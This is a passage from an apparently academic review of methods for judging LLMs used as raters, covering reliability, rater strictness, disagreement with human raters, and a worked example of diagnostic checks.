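Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. If a judge's error variance is 0.3 and the variance in text quality is 0.7, the reliability is 0.70. If the same judge rates texts whose quality has half the standard deviation, the variance in quality is 0.175 and the reliability drops to 0.37.

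In an experiment with a related coefficient, Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for verdicts without any errors. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed. Zhu concludes that claims about a judge require correct labels or several wordings of the prompt. Choi and colleagues varied the wording, but whether a model reaches their threshold of 0.7 still depends on the texts.

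Their own results also count against the rule. When GPT-4o rated how natural conversation replies were on a three-point scale, its reliability was 0.57, low enough to be diagnosed as a fundamental limitation. It rose to 0.83 with more detailed instructions, and to 0.95 with a five-point scale and the original level of detail. A longer scale carries more information per rating, but the model and the conversations were the same. When the models rated whether a reply was understandable, yes or no, all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. Since all of them scored low, the yes-or-no scale or a lack of variety among the replies is a more likely cause than seven separate limitations.

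High reliability doesn't rule out a failure to follow instructions either. The method estimates quality from each judge's own ratings and requires a to be positive. If a judge always reads the scale backwards, the method will treat the texts the judge considers worst as the best, and the judge's reliability will be as high as if it had read the scale correctly. The main measure of agreement with people could miss this, since it compares distributions of estimated quality rather than the estimates for each text. Choi and colleagues also plotted estimated quality against human scores, which would reveal the reversal.

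#### Separating strictness from judgment

A related method gives each rater a term for strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses such a model, called a many-facet Rasch model, for ratings of summaries:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − strictness − difficulty of the criterion − threshold

Two raters can then agree about which summaries are better even if one gives everything lower scores.

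Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this kind of model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The language models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The order of the comments based on their answers closely matched the order based on human ratings, with a correlation of 0.92. However, the language models needed stronger evidence than people did to say that a comment dehumanised someone or called for violence. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general ability index tended to be more reluctant to label comments as hateful (*r* = 0.52). Comparing raw scores could therefore make some of the more capable models look like worse judges when they mainly use a different cut-off.

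The thresholds between answers can also show whether raters use a scale as intended. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, even though the models agreed well with one another about violence. People had trouble with some of the same questions, and all three had been reduced from five answers to two in the human dataset. So although the models' results look like a failure to follow the scale, the questions may have offered more answers than people or models could use.

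### Capable models that still disagree with people

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models can replace the people who check sentence pairs for linguistic tests. They used 348 pairs from BLiMP, an English collection in which linguists label one sentence of each pair as acceptable. About 20 people had chosen the sentence in each pair that they found more natural. In 19 pairs, at most half of them had chosen the sentence labeled acceptable.

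Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna received much the same request. They agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. The high overall agreement had hidden this gap, and format problems can't explain it because every reply was readable.

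The models may have applied the wrong criterion, judging textbook grammar when the prompt asked for a first impression. This is plausible, since *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* found that GPT-4o could match either experts or ordinary speakers, depending on how the prompt framed the question. Tang and Qu later made the request more explicit by showing the models the label and asking whether most native speakers would agree with it. The models then caught 28–40% of the rejected pairs but also raised more false alarms. Overall, they did at best about as well as one person.

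Other evidence suggests that the judgment itself is at fault. Tang and Qu scored ten smaller models by the probabilities they assigned to sentences, a method that needs no instructions. On English and Quebec French pairs whose label people supported, these models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate when Gemini had flagged the pair than when it hadn't. They were also less accurate on pairs that a single person had flagged, but by only 13.7 points. If Gemini had merely misunderstood the request, there would be no obvious reason for its mistakes to coincide with those of models that received no request. Tang and Qu suggest that the models learned similar preferences from similar text, though their data show only that the errors coincide. A Dutch replication found a gap of 13.4 points.

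The 19 rejected English pairs are too few for a precise estimate of how many the models miss. In Quebec French, where people had rejected 112 labels, the models caught 38–46% of them and a single person caught 50%. Whether these misses show poor judgment also depends on the standard. The models were bad at identifying what speakers accept but very good at reproducing the linguists' labels.

#### When the human raters barely agree

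A low score is even harder to interpret if people disagree about the ratings. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models rated how comprehensive each step of the analysis was, using the court's reasoning as a reference. The correlation with the students' average rating was only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

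The models agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but can't replace human raters. However, the students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues say the students' alpha was low because nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. That lack of variation would also lower the models' correlations with the students.

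A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three students has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would then have an expected correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two thirds of that, while Claude's 0.16 is about one third, so Claude's score still looks weak.

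The models were also consistent only when rating comprehensiveness. When they rated how concise the analyses were, their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. Yet both groups ranked the three prompts that Raina and colleagues had given GPT-5.4 in the same order of quality. The study therefore supports using these models to compare prompts more strongly than to score individual analyses. It provides little evidence about whether the models' low correlations come from poor legal judgment.

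### Two models with the same correlation

In this invented example, models A and B rate 1,000 words for concreteness from 1 to 5, and both models' ratings correlate at 0.42 with human ratings. Model A rates only 60% of the words for concreteness, but it judges those fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7. It rates the other 40% for familiarity, which is unrelated to concreteness in this list, so its overall correlation is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 by the formula for unrelated ratings. Model B rates every word for concreteness but judges it badly. The evaluator knows only the two overall correlations and runs these checks in order.

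| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation between two groups of human raters | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Valid-response rate | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 3. Correlation between two runs of the same prompt | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 4. Correlation between runs after reversing the scale and converting back | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5. Correlation of the concreteness ratings with human familiarity ratings | 0.28 | 0.01 |
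| 6. Correlation of probability-weighted ratings with human concreteness ratings | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 7. The same for written ratings, after adding "Ignore how well known the word is" | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 8. Correlation with human familiarity ratings when asked for familiarity | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The evaluator first checks that people agree in their ratings, as they do here, because without that agreement no later check can be informative. The evaluator then counts invalid outputs, which are too rare to explain the low correlations. The third check rules out random numbers. Both models also use the whole scale, so neither gives the same answer to every word.

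Next, the evaluator changes the instruction but not the words being rated, as Farajidizaji and Raina did with other tasks. Both models reverse their ratings when the scale is reversed, so they use the descriptions of its two ends. The models first differ in the fifth check. Model A's concreteness ratings are related to familiarity, unlike Model B's, which suggests that Model A sometimes applies the wrong criterion.

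The probability readout helps neither model. This doesn't show that both judge badly, because a weighted rating still depends on the model finding the right criterion. The added sentence addresses that step and contains no information about how people rate any word. With it, Model A's correlation rises to 0.68, while Model B's hardly changes. With 1,000 words, the standard error of these correlations is below 0.03, so Model A's gain is much too large to be chance. An evaluator who had tried dozens of sentences and kept the best would still need to confirm the gain on new words.

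The last check matters because Model B could have some other difficulty with rating tasks. It rates familiarity well with the same words, scale and answer format, so it can carry out rating instructions and its trouble is specific to concreteness. It may still be misreading the word "concreteness", so the evaluator should also try defining it, for example as how far people can experience what a word refers to through their senses. If the correlation stays near 0.42, poor judgment becomes the best explanation of Model B's score.

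A linguist who concluded from the original scores that neither model knows much about concreteness would be wrong about Model A. A company that has to use the original prompt should reject both models, but if it can add one sentence to it, it should choose Model A.
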